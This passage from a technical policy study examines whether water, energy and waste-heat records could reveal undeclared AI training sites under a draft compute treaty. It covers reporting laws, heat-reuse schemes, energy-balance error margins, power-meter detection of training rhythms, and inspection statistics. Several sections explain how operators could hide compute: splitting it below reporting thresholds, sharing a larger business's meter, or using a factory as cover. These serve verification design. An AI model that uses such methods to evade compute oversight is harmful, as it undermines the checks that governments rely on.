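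New Jersey collects some of the most useful data for checking a site's size. According to *Data centers must report water, energy use under new law* (Nieto-Munoz, 2026), the data include total energy use, separate figures for cooling and IT equipment, peak daily water use and backup power supplies. The state's energy regulator could use these figures to compare the cooling load with the computing load. But the law limits what the public can obtain through records requests, and an environmental campaigner quoted in the article objects that nobody has to audit the reports.

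Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's AB 93, which would have required data centre operators to disclose and certify their water use when seeking a local business licence (Office of Assemblymember Diane Papan, *Governor Vetoes Papan Bill to Track Data Center Water Use*, 2025). Within a year, in September 2026, he signed seven data centre laws, three of which require disclosure of water and other resource use, according to Ortiz (*Newsom clamps down on California data centers*, 2026).

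Earlier versions of that year's bills were detailed. AB 1577 called for monthly water and energy figures, according to DLA Piper's *California bills and federal actions focus on data center water* (2026). AB 2619, as quoted in Caltech's *State Legislative Proposals on Reporting on the Water Use of Data Centers* (2026), would have made operators estimate their water use for the highest day, the highest month and an average year, under penalty of perjury. Such estimates would help distinguish, before construction, a site with cooling towers that run year-round from one that uses water sprays only in summer.

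Some states restrict water-intensive cooling for good environmental reasons, but these rules can reduce the evidence available to a verifier. Oklahoma now treats groundwater used for data centre cooling as "waste" unless the site uses low-consumption, closed-loop technology. Idaho requires new data centres to use closed-loop cooling or take water from an existing municipal or district system.

Even without exemptions, reporting laws would leave out many computer rooms that ordinary companies run for themselves. Masanet cites an estimate of about 13,000 such midsize data centres in the United States and notes that many outside the technology industry may never disclose their water use. One of these could house an AI cluster alongside a bank's or manufacturer's own servers.

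### China's energy reviews

China's most relevant records come from approvals for energy use. Under measures the National Development and Reform Commission issued in 2023, a developer generally needs an energy review before building a new investment project that would use at least 1,000 tonnes of standard coal equivalent or 5 million kilowatt-hours of electricity a year. The electricity threshold corresponds to an average demand of 571 kW, including cooling, which is close to the EU's threshold of 500 kW of IT equipment.

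The developer sends the national or local authorities a report on the planned equipment and its expected energy use. Many local authorities publish their approvals but not the full reports. The approvals often include the project's name, its owner and an energy or PUE limit. For a 1 MW site, an outsider could learn far more from such a notice than from a satellite image.

Projects that involve state secrets do not need a separate review. A foreign verifier would also depend on the Chinese authorities to publish the notices, and could not treat a missing notice as proof that no site existed. The EU's exemption for defence data centres creates a similar gap, although a treaty could require states to declare such sites to inspectors without making them public.

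China requires a separate permit to take water from rivers, lakes and aquifers, except for small household uses. As in the United States, a site that buys water from a city's supply does not need its own withdrawal permit.

### Which rules reach the three example sites?

The table assumes that each site is new and in a place where the rule applies. "With a tower" means that the rule would apply if the site used a cooling tower all year. Using one all year is unlikely at 16 kW and uncommon at 1 MW.

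| Rule | Threshold | 16 kW | 1 MW | 10 MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU data centre reports | 500 kW of installed IT power | No | Yes | Yes |
| China's energy review | 5 million kWh a year, or 1,000 tonnes of coal equivalent | No | Yes | Yes |
| Nebraska and South Dakota reports | 10 MW | No | No | Yes |
| Utah water reports | 75 acre-feet a year and 10,000 square feet | No | No | With a tower |
| English withdrawal licence | More than 20 m³ a day from the site's own source | No | With a tower | With a tower |
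| Minnesota withdrawal permit | More than 10,000 gallons a day or 1 million a year from the site's own source | No | With a tower | With a tower |
| Ohio withdrawal registration | Capacity above 100,000 gallons a day from the site's own source | No | No | With a tower |
| New York City and British tower registers | Any qualifying tower | With a tower | With a tower | With a tower |
| French tower rules | Declaration at any size, registration from 3 MW of heat | Declaration, with a tower | Declaration, with a tower | Registration, with a tower |
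| EU refrigerant logs | Usually 5 tonnes of CO₂ equivalent per unit | Possibly | Usually, with compressors | Usually, with compressors |

Only the two rules based on electricity or IT equipment, in the EU and China, reliably cover the 1 MW site whatever its cooling method. They apply to each site or project separately, so a company training one model across many sites, each below the threshold, could operate a large total capacity without filing a report under these rules. The draft AI treaty discussed earlier avoids this by counting chips as one cluster if they run a workload together, but someone would first have to discover that the chips were being used this way.

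### The dispute over Google's water in The Dalles

Water-use records can be hard to obtain even when they exist and the site is well known. Since 2006, Google has operated data centres in The Dalles, an Oregon city of about 16,000 people. In 2021 it was negotiating with the city over water for two more. *The Oregonian*, the state's largest newspaper, asked the city how much water Google already used.

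The city refused, arguing that the figures were a trade secret. The newspaper appealed to the county's district attorney, who ordered the city to release them. The city then sued the newspaper to keep them private, and Google agreed to cover the city's legal costs. After 13 months the city dropped the case and released ten years of records.

Google used 355 million gallons in 2021, more than a quarter of the water the city supplied and nearly triple what it had used five years earlier. That is about 973,000 gallons a day, almost eight times the use of the 10 MW example site with cooling towers.

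### Trade secrets and the public interest

The trade-secret argument has some technical basis. If the towers in The Dalles had operated all year like those in the earlier calculation, their water use would correspond to about 78 MW of heat. A competitor could combine that estimate with several years of water bills to track the site's growth, though the result would be rough. The argument is much weaker for a dry-cooled site.

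Operators also cite security, because detailed records may identify equipment that an attacker could damage. Developers often ask local officials to sign confidentiality agreements while negotiating a project, partly to keep competitors and land speculators from learning about it. These concerns are stronger for pipe layouts and site plans than for yearly water totals. Ortiz reports that Newsom vetoed California's 2025 bill for a different reason, the concern that regulation could hold back the growth of AI.

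The reply in The Dalles was that the water belonged to a public system and residents could not judge the new agreement without knowing how much one customer already took. New Jersey's governor, Mikie Sherrill, made a similar case for the state's 2026 law, complaining that companies treat their usage statistics "like a trade secret". A water shortage affects everyone on the system, while it is harder to show that publishing an annual figure hurts a company competitively. Google itself now publishes yearly water figures for individual data centre locations.

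Utah publishes water withdrawals but keeps plans for treatment and reuse confidential. This compromise answers most of the public's questions without disclosing how the cooling system works. A verifier may need more, including equipment lists and electricity readings. Officials could see these confidentially, as they already do under the EU rules, but journalists and foreign governments would then have to trust those officials.

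## Would reusing waste heat hide a site's thermal output?

Selling a site's heat can cut the amount its outdoor coolers release, especially in winter. It also gives the owner an ordinary reason to have pumps, large pipes and a heavy electricity supply. But the computers still produce as much heat and draw as much power as before. At 1 MW and above, a sale to an outside buyer also creates contracts, pipes and meter readings that a site with rooftop chillers would not have. No operator is known to have used heat reuse to conceal an AI training site. Such concealment would be easiest to detect on a city heat network and hardest at a large factory.

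### From server to radiator

Most data centres simply expel their heat (Daftari, 2026, *The AI boom is giving data center waste heat a second life*). The main alternative is district heating. Rosenow (2026), in *District heating*, describes a heat network as insulated pipes that carry hot water from a central source to many buildings. Each building takes heat from the water through a heat exchanger and returns the cooled water for reheating. A data centre can join the network as an extra heat source.

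The heat first has to get from the servers into water. Warm exhaust air heats the water through a coil, while liquid coolant heats it through a plate heat exchanger, a stack of thin metal plates with coolant and water on opposite sides of each plate. If the water is too cool for the customer, a heat pump raises its temperature. The heat pump runs the same cycle as an air conditioner but moves heat from the servers' water into the customer's water instead of the outdoor air. In a factory, the heat might warm wash water or drying air instead of radiators.

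A heat meter at the handover point measures what the buyer receives. It combines a flow meter with two thermometers, one in the supply pipe and one in the return pipe:

Heat delivered = mass flow × 4.19 kJ per kg per °C × temperature difference

If the buyer pays by this reading, both sides have a reason to keep it accurate.

### Are the servers hot enough?

Heat recovered from air-cooled servers produces only fairly cool water. Operators typically supply the servers with air at about 25 °C, according to Zhang and colleagues, and the air leaves perhaps 10 to 15 °C warmer. The water heated by this air in the coil comes out cooler than the air itself. Danish data centres typically provide water at 30 °C, while district heating networks there send it out at about 70 °C, according to an article from DK Havenergi.

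Liquid-cooled servers can supply heat at a higher temperature. Nvidia's current racks can return coolant at about 55 °C, which can supply water at about 50 °C through a heat exchanger. Operators who keep their coolant cooler to reduce the chips' electricity use supply heat customers with cooler water.

The temperatures below are typical engineering values, and individual customers can differ by 10 °C or more.

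| Customer | Water temperature needed | With air-cooled servers (about 30 °C) | With liquid-cooled servers (about 50 °C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swimming pool | 35–40 °C, for a pool at 27–30 °C | Small heat pump | Heat exchanger only |
| New building with underfloor heating | 30–40 °C | Small heat pump, or none | Heat exchanger only |
| Greenhouse | 40–60 °C | Heat pump | Often a heat exchanger only |
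| Danish heat network | About 70 °C | Heat pump | Smaller heat pump |
| Older city network in cold weather | 80–120 °C | Large heat pump | Heat pump |
| Factory washing and pasteurising | 60–90 °C | Heat pump | Heat pump |
| Factory steam | Above 100 °C | Rarely practical | Rarely practical |

### The balance for 1 MW

A heat pump's coefficient of performance (COP) is the heat it delivers divided by the electricity it uses. With a COP of 4, a quarter of the delivered heat comes from the pump's own electricity and the rest from the servers. For 1 MW of server heat:

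Electricity for the heat pump = 1 ÷ (4 − 1) ≈ 0.33 MW

Heat delivered = 1 + 0.33 ≈ 1.33 MW

The 16 kW site would need about 5 kW for its heat pump and deliver 21 kW of heat. The 10 MW site would need 3.3 MW and deliver 13.3 MW.

The COP falls as the temperature gap widens. Its theoretical maximum is the delivery temperature in kelvin divided by the gap. Raising heat from 30 to 70 °C gives a maximum of 343 ÷ 40, or about 8.6. If real machines reach roughly half the maximum, the results for 1 MW of server heat are:

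| Task | COP | Electricity for the heat pump | Heat delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 °C to 70 °C | About 8.6 | 0.13 MW | 1.13 MW |
| 30 °C to 70 °C | About 4 | 0.33 MW | 1.33 MW |
| 30 °C to 120 °C | About 2.2 | 0.83 MW | 1.83 MW |

Whether reuse raises a site's power use depends on the cooling it replaces. A direct-expansion unit that moves 3 kW of heat for every 1 kW of electricity it draws already works as a heat pump with a COP of 4, so sending its condenser heat to a customer at a similar temperature barely changes the site's power use. A dry cooler uses electricity only for fans and pumps, so replacing it with a heat pump could raise the 1 MW site's demand by nearly a third.

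This extra demand can confuse a verifier. If the network company owns the heat pump, the 0.33 MW appears on the company's meter, not the site's. In Germany, operators leave out electricity for equipment that only upgrades waste heat when they calculate whether a new data centre meets its PUE limit. A site with 1 MW of IT power and a declared PUE of 1.2 could therefore draw 1.53 MW if the heat pump is on its own meter. An inspector who expected 1.2 MW might wrongly suspect undeclared servers.

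The buyer's meter gives a better estimate of the heat than any photograph. Suppose it shows an average of 1.33 MW and the inspector knows only that the heat pump's COP is between 3 and 5. The servers must then have supplied between 0.89 and 1.07 MW. The whole site may produce more heat, because the meter doesn't measure any that leaves through other coolers.

The pipes are also large. If the network's water arrives at 40 °C and leaves at 70 °C, carrying 1.33 MW takes about 10.6 kg of water a second and needs a pipe roughly 10 cm across inside its insulation. A second pipe of the same size brings the cooled water back. Contractors normally have to dig up a street to reach a public network. The 16 kW site would need only about 10 litres a minute, which ordinary household plumbing can carry.

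Some new products use waste heat without delivering it to anyone. Daftari describes a machine from the Montana company AirJoule Technologies that captures moisture from the air and uses waste heat to turn it into up to 2,000 litres of water a day. The first unit has gone to a data centre south of Paris and should start running before the end of 2026. Condensing 2,000 litres a day releases heat at an average of about 57 kW, which the machine still has to pass to its surroundings.

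### What happens in summer?

Servers can produce as much heat in July as in January, but most heat customers want far less of it in summer. In 2023 Germany's federal government (Bundesregierung) described data-centre heat as low-temperature, produced all year and still largely unused. In August 2026, Network World reported on a planned Polish scheme during a record heatwave in Poland and remarked that more heat would be unwelcome (Cooter, 2026, *Polish data center plans to send its waste heat to the neighbors*).

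Suppose the 1 MW site is the main source for a small network that needs 3 MW in January and 0.4 MW in July, mostly for hot water. In January the network takes all 1.33 MW that the servers and heat pump supply. In July it takes only 0.4 MW, of which 0.3 MW comes from the servers and 0.1 MW from the heat pump's electricity. The site has to release the other 0.7 MW of server heat outdoors. A city network that needs 40 MW in July could still take all the site's heat, unless waste incinerators or other cheap sources already meet the summer demand.

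Even a site with a year-round customer for its heat usually keeps enough coolers for its full load, because the heat pump can fail or the network can close a pipe for repairs, and the servers may have only a few minutes of stored cold water. Reuse therefore seldom changes the number of fans an analyst can count in a photograph. The exception is a site that buys cooling from a utility, as some in Stockholm can. Its main coolers may be at the utility's plant, but the utility measures the cooling it supplies.

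Thermal images are less reliable at sites that reuse waste heat. The heating network takes the most heat on cold winter nights, which are normally a good time to look for warm coolers. Cold coolers in January would therefore not show that the computers were off. A verifier would also need summer images or the heat buyer's records.

### Projects already running

The heat-reuse projects range from about 15 kW to more than 10 MW. Their operators usually publish yearly totals rather than monthly heat deliveries, so analysts have to infer the seasonal pattern from what they know about the customer.

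*Danish data center is converting server heat into useful household energy* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that Meta's data centre in Odense, Denmark, now supplies heat to thousands of household radiators. The original plan was to recover up to 100 gigawatt-hours a year for about 6,900 homes. That is an average of 11 MW, slightly less than the largest example site could deliver, and most of the demand is in winter. The local heating company, Fjernvarme Fyn, runs the heat pumps, so it has its own record of the heat.

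A bigger scheme is starting near Helsinki. Its first phase, at Hepokorpi and Kirkkonummi, has a combined heat pump capacity of 80 MW, supplied by data-centre water at about 30 °C (Horn, 2026). Hepokorpi starts with 16 heat pumps, and the plans allow for 36. The plant is too new to have a meaningful yearly total.

In Mäntsälä, a Finnish town of about 20,000 people, the AI cloud company Nebius runs a data centre that has supplied heat to the local network since 2015. It provides roughly 20 gigawatt-hours a year, enough for about 2,500 homes, or 2.3 MW on average. The site had a capacity of about 25 MW in 2024, so the town could use only a small part of the heat the site was able to produce. An estimate of the site's capacity based on its heat sales would have been about ten times too low. However, the site has large numbers of AI chips, and Nebius advertises its heat sales.

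Stockholm has many smaller suppliers. *In Stockholm, the heat pouring off the city's data centres* (Journals, 2026) reports that data centres warm about 30,000 apartments there each year. One supplier, Pionen, is in a former civil defence bunker beneath a park. According to its published figures, its heat pumps take about 0.7 MW from the servers and deliver just under 1 MW at 68 °C, which implies a COP of about 3.5. An aerial photograph would reveal very little about a data centre inside solid rock, but these figures give its approximate size. The network pays suppliers more for their heat when the weather is colder.

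The British company Deep Green installed a computer the size of a washing machine at a public swimming pool in Exmouth, England, in 2023. Customers use the machine for AI and other computing, and oil around the servers captures the heat. Deep Green estimated that the machine would heat the pool to about 30 °C for 60% of the time, cut the gas needed for the pool by 62%, and avoid about 26 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. Burning enough gas to emit 26 tonnes would provide an average of about 15 kW of heat, close to the output of the smallest example site. An indoor pool loses heat all year, mainly through evaporation, so its demand varies much less with the seasons than a heat network's.

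### Duties to reuse heat and report it

Article 26 of the EU's 2023 Energy Efficiency Directive requires member states to ensure that data centres with a total rated energy input above 1 MW use their waste heat, unless the operator shows that this is not technically or economically feasible. The middle example site would be just above this threshold once its cooling is included.

An operator planning a new site above 1 MW, or a major refurbishment of an existing one, must also compare the costs and benefits of supplying heat. Guidance from the European Commission (2024) recommends looking for heat demand nearby and on district networks. Heating companies also have a reason to look for data centres, because waste heat helps them meet the directive's standards for efficient networks. Even if an operator successfully claims that reuse is not feasible, officials will still have an analysis of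 the site's heat.

The yearly EU reports for sites of 500 kW or more include the amount of heat reused and its average temperature. The reporting rules also require operators to keep records of their measuring points and meters for at least ten years (European Commission). An inspector who doubted a figure could therefore ask which meter it came from.

Germany's 2023 Energy Efficiency Act requires data centres that open on or after 1 July 2026 to reuse at least 10% of their energy. The quota rises to 15% for sites opening from July 2027 and 20% from July 2028. Operators have two years after opening to comply. The act exempts them if, for example, a nearby heating network does not accept an offer of heat at cost within six months.

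These quotas still allow a site to release most of its heat outdoors. With 1 MW of IT power and a PUE of 1.2, a 20% quota requires an average of 0.24 MW of reuse, which leaves 0.96 MW to release.

The act's reporting rules may help a verifier more than its quotas do. Operators must publish how much heat each data centre released to air, water or the ground, how much it delivered to customers, and the average temperature of each. A verifier can add the two amounts and compare the total with the site's electricity use. The two figures should be close, whatever share of the heat went to customers.

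Germany also has a public waste-heat platform that lists the company, the address, the yearly heat, the maximum thermal output and profiles of when the heat is available, except for trade secrets and security-sensitive details. Companies must submit data if their total energy use exceeds 2.5 gigawatt-hours a year. A company with a dozen of the smallest example sites, at 26 kW each, would exceed that threshold and could come under the rule. However, official guidance lets companies omit minor heat sources, and the act exempts the armed forces and intelligence services. The fine for a missing or false entry is at most €50,000.

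A government bill, the Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Beschleunigung der Umsetzung der Energieeffizienzrichtlinie* (2026), would relax several of these duties:

| Rule | 2023 act | 2026 bill |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest data centre covered | 300 kW of connected power | 500 kW of installed IT power |
| Reuse quotas for new sites | 10%, 15% and 20% | The same, with more exemptions |
| Time to comply after opening | Two years | Four years |
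| Heating the site's own offices | Does not count | Counts |
| Yearly data that operators publish on each site | All required figures | The same, except trade secrets and confidential information |
| Waste-heat platform | Companies above 2.5 GWh a year | Companies above 23.6 GWh a year, and every data centre above 1 MW of total input |

The bill would let a site miss its quota if it is connected to a heat network. It would also exempt sites with no reasonable way to connect, but their operators would have to show this with a cost-benefit analysis that covers seasonal demand. In *Data centre update*, the law firm Gleiss Lutz expects this exemption to matter a great deal in practice, because sites often lack suitable customers for their heat. It adds that the government mainly wants to give large AI data centres more choice of location.

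Parliament first debated the bill in late September 2026. Bitkom (2026), Germany's digital industry association, called for further changes and for rules in line with the rest of Europe. Oder (2026) reported in *Anhörung zum Energieeffizienzgesetz* that industry and environmental groups disagreed about the concessions before an expert hearing in early October. Parliament appears not to have held a final vote by early December, so the 2023 act still applies.

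The bill would leave a verifier without official access with less information. Operators would still have to publish yearly figures for each site, but they could leave out trade secrets and confidential information. A company could also run about a hundred 26 kW sites before it had to use the platform. The 1 MW example site would still have to be listed there, but its operator could leave the entry unchanged for up to four years.

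### Could heat reuse pass as an innocent explanation?

Supplying heat would explain why a building contains pumps and draws a lot of power. A verifier can test that explanation by comparing the building's electricity use with its heat output. A heat pump that draws on a river or outdoor air delivers perhaps three times as much heat as the electricity it uses. When the heat comes from servers, as in the 1 MW example, the servers and heat pump together use 1.33 MW of electricity and deliver 1.33 MW of heat, a ratio of one.

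An electric boiler also has a ratio of about one, but it draws less power when heat demand falls, while servers that run all summer keep drawing power. The test needs readings from both the electricity and heat meters, which usually requires cooperation from a utility or the heat buyer. An inspector can settle any remaining doubt by looking at the machine.

To hide an undeclared site's heat in a city network, the operator would have to tell the heating company the temperature, maximum output and hours of supply, because the company needs these details to plan around a new source. The company's engineers also visit the connection, and its control room would probably notice if 1.33 MW of heat stopped arriving. If a treaty required the site to shut down, the company's records could show when the heat stopped. They would not prove that the computers had stopped too, since the operator could have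 switched to the backup coolers.

Heating a single pool or apartment building creates much less evidence. The owner and a plumber may be the only outsiders who know about the arrangement, and the pipes never leave the property. The 16 kW site produces enough heat in a day to warm the water for about 70 flats, assuming 100 litres each and a rise of 45 °C. Because the site wouldn't need to release that heat outdoors, it might not even have a condenser running outside. But a site this small was already hard to recognise from outside, so reusing its heat takes little evidence away from a verifier, and the meter still records its electricity use.

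Heating a swimming pool would not explain where a larger site's heat goes. By Deep Green's figures, the Exmouth pool needs an average of about 24 kW, so 1 MW would supply more than 40 such pools. If all of it went into one 25-metre pool, the water would warm by nearly 2 °C an hour. An operator who claimed that a pool took the heat from a 1 MW site would still need large coolers for almost all of that heat.

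A large factory would be the most plausible cover. A factory with 20 MW of boilers could get 7% of its heat from 1.33 MW of waste heat, provided it needed enough hot water below about 90 °C. The pipes might stay inside the fence, and if the factory owned the computers, there would be no contract for selling the heat. Cooling towers and heavy power lines would also look normal there. A 10 MW site would be harder to explain, because few factories can use 13 MW of low-temperature heat all year.

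The factory's energy bills would still change. Replacing 1.33 MW of heat from gas boilers that are 90% efficient would save about 13 gigawatt-hours of gas a year and add nearly 12 gigawatt-hours of electricity. A heat pump that recovered the factory's own waste heat with a COP of 4 would save the same amount of gas but add only about 3 gigawatt-hours of electricity. An energy regulator that saw the larger increase would have good reason to ask what the factory had installed.

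## What can cooling data prove about the computing inside?

An inspector with access to a site can compare the heat leaving it with the electricity entering it. This can uncover power the operator has not accounted for, but it reveals little about what the chips compute. An electricity meter is more useful for that, because it can record rapid changes in power that have almost vanished by the time the heat gets outdoors.

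### The energy balance

Apart from heat stored briefly in water and metal, the energy entering and leaving a site should match:

Electricity in = heat to outdoor air + heat carried off by water + heat delivered to customers

The inspector can do this sum for the whole site or for the computer room alone. The whole-site balance has to include the electricity used for cooling, and the airflow through dozens of outdoor fans is difficult to measure. The computer room is usually more practical, because most of its heat leaves through a few pipes and ducts.

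The heat a liquid carries is flow × heat capacity × temperature rise, which is also how heat meters in reuse schemes calculate it. A mixture with 25% antifreeze carries roughly 5% less heat per litre than water, so an inspector who assumed plain water would overestimate the heat.

Some heat also bypasses the liquid. *Job Class Thermal Intent Aware Liquid Cooling Allocation for AI Data Centers* (Sunkara, 2026) simulates liquid-cooled racks and includes a term for heat leaking into the room. With its values, a rack at 62 °C in a room at 22 °C leaks 500 watts. *iDataCool* (2013) reports a similar effect in a real computer cooled with hot water. At a constant flow, the water's temperature rise shrank somewhat as the water got hotter, because the insulation was imperfect.

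### What could a 1 MW balance miss?

Suppose the computer room at the 1 MW site draws 1,000 kW. *Design of an energy aware petaflops class high performance cluster* (2023) describes a system in which liquid removes 75–80% of the heat and air removes the rest. At 75%, the liquid carries 750 kW and the air 250 kW. If both warm by 10 °C, the cooling requires about 18 kg of water and 25 kg of air per second.

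Electricity meters for large commercial customers are typically rated accurate to within 0.1 to 0.2%, and an older class allows 0.5%, according to Parshall. The table uses 0.5%, and the other errors in it are assumptions for this example.

| Measurement | Reading | Assumed error | Error in kW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity to the computers | 1,000 kW | 0.5% | ±5 |
| Heat in the liquid | 750 kW | 2% in flow, 0.2 °C in temperature rise | ±21 |
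| Heat in the air | 250 kW | 10% in flow, 0.5 °C in temperature rise | ±28 |
| Whole balance, if the errors are independent | | | ±35 |
| Whole balance, if all the errors add up | | | ±54 |

An unmetered supply of about 35 kW could therefore go unnoticed. That could power about 35 H100s, or two of the smallest example sites. With the same percentage errors, the balance could miss 350 kW at the 10 MW site but less than 0.6 kW at the 16 kW site.

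Comparing electricity use with heat output can reveal undeclared servers only if their power is missing from one of the two measurements. If an operator adds 200 kW of undeclared servers behind the main meter, electricity and heat both rise by 200 kW and still match. The inspector would have to notice that the total was too high for the declared chips, which is hard when nobody knows exactly how busy those chips were.

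Power companies face the same limitation when they look for theft by subtracting their customers' meter readings from the supply to an area. Parshall describes how British Columbia's power company used this method, along with smart meters and other analysis, to find cannabis growers who were stealing electricity, but the subtraction could not have found growers who paid for theirs. Parshall estimates that each site used some 20–40 kW, about as much as 16 AI chips with their cooling.

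A full day of readings is much safer than a spot check, because water stores heat. A 28-cubic-metre tank, the size in one of the designs described earlier, absorbs about 117 megajoules when it warms by 1 °C, which is nearly two minutes of heat from the 1 MW site. That 1 °C change would distort an hour's heat balance by about 3%, but a day's by only 0.1%. In simulations for *Modeling Liquid-Cooled Data Centers in EnergyPlus* (2026), the cooling water took up to seven minutes to settle within 0.1 °C of its target after the computing load changed.

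Averaging over a longer period does not correct a badly calibrated meter, but permanently installed meters can still detect changes well because a constant error does not hide a sudden increase. Parshall compared two electricity meters on either side of a transformer on the Caltech campus and found that they tracked each other to within about 0.02% of the load, although each was rated at 0.5%.

Parshall also subtracted the metered loads on that campus from the incoming supply. The remainder typically fluctuated by 3.6–5.3 kW, so a 26 kW load switching on would be five to seven times the usual fluctuation. But about once a day, ordinary equipment caused a jump of 19–24 kW, which is much closer to 26 kW. A load already running when monitoring began would be part of the baseline and not show up until it switched off.

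### From power to computation

Even a perfect power reading leaves the amount of computation uncertain, because the energy needed for each operation depends on the number format and the data. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) measures this uncertainty on Nvidia A100 chips, assuming a perfect meter and a verifier who can confirm that the declared work ran in its declared number format.

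In the worst case, the meter could not rule out hidden computation equal to 1.16 times what the machine could do in the declared format. The figure can exceed 1 because chips work faster in some formats than in others. The 1.16 figure is a cautious upper limit, but in an experiment the researchers did hide work equal to 0.41 of the machine's capacity.

The limit falls to 0.059 if the verifier can also rerun the declared work and observe the chips' clock speed, and if several assumptions about the hidden work hold. Kimpson and colleagues say that no method of observing the clock speed is ready for use. A verifier with only cooling data would be in an even weaker position, because errors in the heat measurements would add to this uncertainty.

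### How heat smooths out the training rhythm

When many chips train a model together, they alternate between computing at high power and exchanging results at lower power. In large runs, each cycle often takes about a second. Inference on a busy service has no such regular cycle, so this pattern helps distinguish training from inference.

Water and metal take time to warm and cool, which smooths the rhythm out. Engineers describe this delay with a time constant, the time a temperature takes to complete about 63% of its response to a sudden change. For a regular, wave-like variation in power:

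Remaining share = 1 ÷ √(1 + (2π × time constant ÷ cycle length)²)

With a time constant of 60 seconds and a one-second cycle, the variation shrinks to about 1/377 of its original size.

The 60-second value comes from Chaudhary, Bera and colleagues (2026). In *A Hierarchical Semi-Markov Load Model for AI Data Centers*, they use it for air-handling equipment and use 120 seconds for chillers, but they did not check either value against metered cooling equipment. Sunkara's simulation implies about 8 seconds for a rack at full coolant flow and 87 seconds at minimum flow.

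| Equipment | Time constant | Share of a 1-second cycle left | Share of a 10-second cycle left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rack at full coolant flow | 8 s | 1/51 | 1/5 |
| Air handling | 60 s | 1/377 | 1/38 |
| Rack at minimum coolant flow | 87 s | 1/544 | 1/54 |
| Chillers | 120 s | 1/754 | 1/75 |

Suppose power falls by 30% during each pause and the exhaust air is normally 10 °C warmer than the intake. If the exhaust responded instantly, its temperature would swing by 3 °C every second. With a 60-second time constant, the swing is about 0.01 °C, far too small to notice among gusts of wind and changes in fan speed. If the heat passes through several stages on its way outdoors, each stage reduces the swing further.

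Slower changes in power can still show up in cooling data. Training runs regularly save their progress, and Chaudhary and colleagues model each save as a pause of 30 seconds to three minutes in which power falls to 40% of its usual level. With a 60-second time constant, the temperature would fall about 39% of the way to its new steady level in the shortest pause and 95% in the longest.

This would still be weak evidence of AI training. Sunkara models the same saves as bursts of 5 to 15 seconds in which power rises by 25–35%, so whether power rises or falls during a save may depend on the system. Long scientific simulations also save their progress. The cooling controls further complicate the signal by adjusting the coolant flow, typically 30 to 50 seconds after the heat changes.

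### Detecting the rhythm at the electricity meter

An electricity meter on the supply cable avoids the thermal delay. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, by the same three researchers as the A100 study, tests whether such a meter could detect training. They simulated a site where one large training run used 90% of the peak computing power and eight smaller training and fine-tuning jobs shared the rest. For comparison, they simulated the same site with inference in place of the large run.

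The detector divides five minutes of readings into overlapping 16-second pieces. For each piece, it calculates how strongly the power varies at each frequency between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles per second. It then looks for a strong frequency that persists from piece to piece, allowing for slow drift because real training speeds up and slows down. The researchers set the alarm threshold so that 1% of the recordings without the large run would trigger it.

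The detector found at least 96% of the training runs, even when their rhythm drifted a lot. A simpler test for a fixed frequency found 98% of the steady runs but only 23% of those with moderate drift.

The meter has to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. When the researchers averaged over one second, detection fell to 32%. Cooling equipment that averages over a minute would therefore almost certainly lose the signal, as would smart meters that record every 15 minutes.

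The detector picks up a regular schedule rather than training itself, and large batches of inference or a chip's own power controls can produce a similar cycle. The results come entirely from simulated power readings, and the researchers had to design the inference model themselves.

Training at small sites may cycle more slowly than in the simulation. In the three training jobs Parshall analysed, recorded on 8 or 16 H100s, each cycle took 10 to 16 seconds. This is too slow for the detector's search range, so a verifier would need to extend the range to lower frequencies and use longer recordings.

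### Finding 16 chips in electricity records

Parshall's main method uses only ordinary meter data, specifically a customer's average load and load factor (the average load divided by the peak). A typical business has a load factor of about 0.5 because it uses much less power at night. A site that trains continuously has a load factor close to 1.

About 943,000 US commercial buildings, or 16% of the total, use more than 25 kW on average, so high use alone would flag far too many. But few of them use power at such a steady rate. Parshall looked for buildings that average at least 50 kW and have a load factor above 0.9 in a typical month. In a set of real meter readings, 6 of 796 buildings met both criteria. In a simulation of the national building stock, fewer than ten of 492,000 did.

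The real readings are probably more reliable than the simulated demand, which Parshall considers too uneven, but they come mostly from universities and public buildings. If their 0.8% share also held for buildings above 25 kW, about 7,100 would need a closer look, which inspectors could manage. The result supports Parshall's conclusion that a 16-chip site on its own meter would be easy to pick out, though some cold stores and telephone exchanges would be picked out too.

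The site is much harder to find if it shares a meter with a larger business. Parshall assumes that it would escape notice if the business used at least five times as much power, and estimates that about 235,000 US sites are large enough. Inspectors would then have to choose buildings at random. If S hidden sites are spread among N candidates and every visit to the right building succeeds, the number of visits needed for a 95% chance of finding at least one is:

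Visits = N × (1 − 0.05<sup>1/S</sup>)

A training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, a hundred times the draft treaty's ban limit, would need about 130 sites with 16 chips each to finish within two years. The formula gives about 5,300 visits over that time, or fewer than 3,000 a year, compared with the roughly 30,000 inspections the US workplace safety agency carries out each year. If inspectors recognised a hidden site only half the time, they would need about twice as many visits.

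Smaller runs are harder to catch because they need fewer sites. For a run of 10<sup>25</sup> operations, Parshall estimates 13 sites and about 24,000 inspections a year. At the treaty's limit of 10<sup>24</sup>, a single site could finish the run in about two years. By the same calculation, inspectors would have to visit 95% of candidate sites, or about 112,000 a year. Random inspections could therefore plausibly expose a large hidden network, but not a single site that breaks the limit by itself.

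### How many alarms would be false?

A test that flags suspicious buildings could greatly reduce the number of visits, even if most of its alarms were false. As an illustration, suppose 130 of the 235,000 candidates hide a site, and a test catches 90% of the hidden sites but wrongly flags 1% of the other buildings:

True alarms = 130 × 0.90 = 117

False alarms = 234,870 × 0.01 ≈ 2,350

Only about one alarm in 21 would be correct. The owner of a flagged building would probably have done nothing wrong, so an alarm could justify an inspection but not an accusation. The test would still help inspectors, because they would need about 60 visits to flagged buildings, rather than 5,300 random visits, for a 95% chance of finding at least one hidden site.

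A second sign could remove most of the false alarms. The table shows the result if the second sign has the same error rates as the first and inspectors visit only buildings that show both.

| Signs required | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 117 | 2,350 | 5% |
| Two independent signs | 105 | 23 | 82% |
| Two signs, if half the first sign's false alarms also show the second | 105 | 1,175 | 8% |

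Requiring two signs also raises the number of hidden sites missed from 13 to 25. That may be acceptable when the aim is to find at least one site in a network, but not when every site matters.

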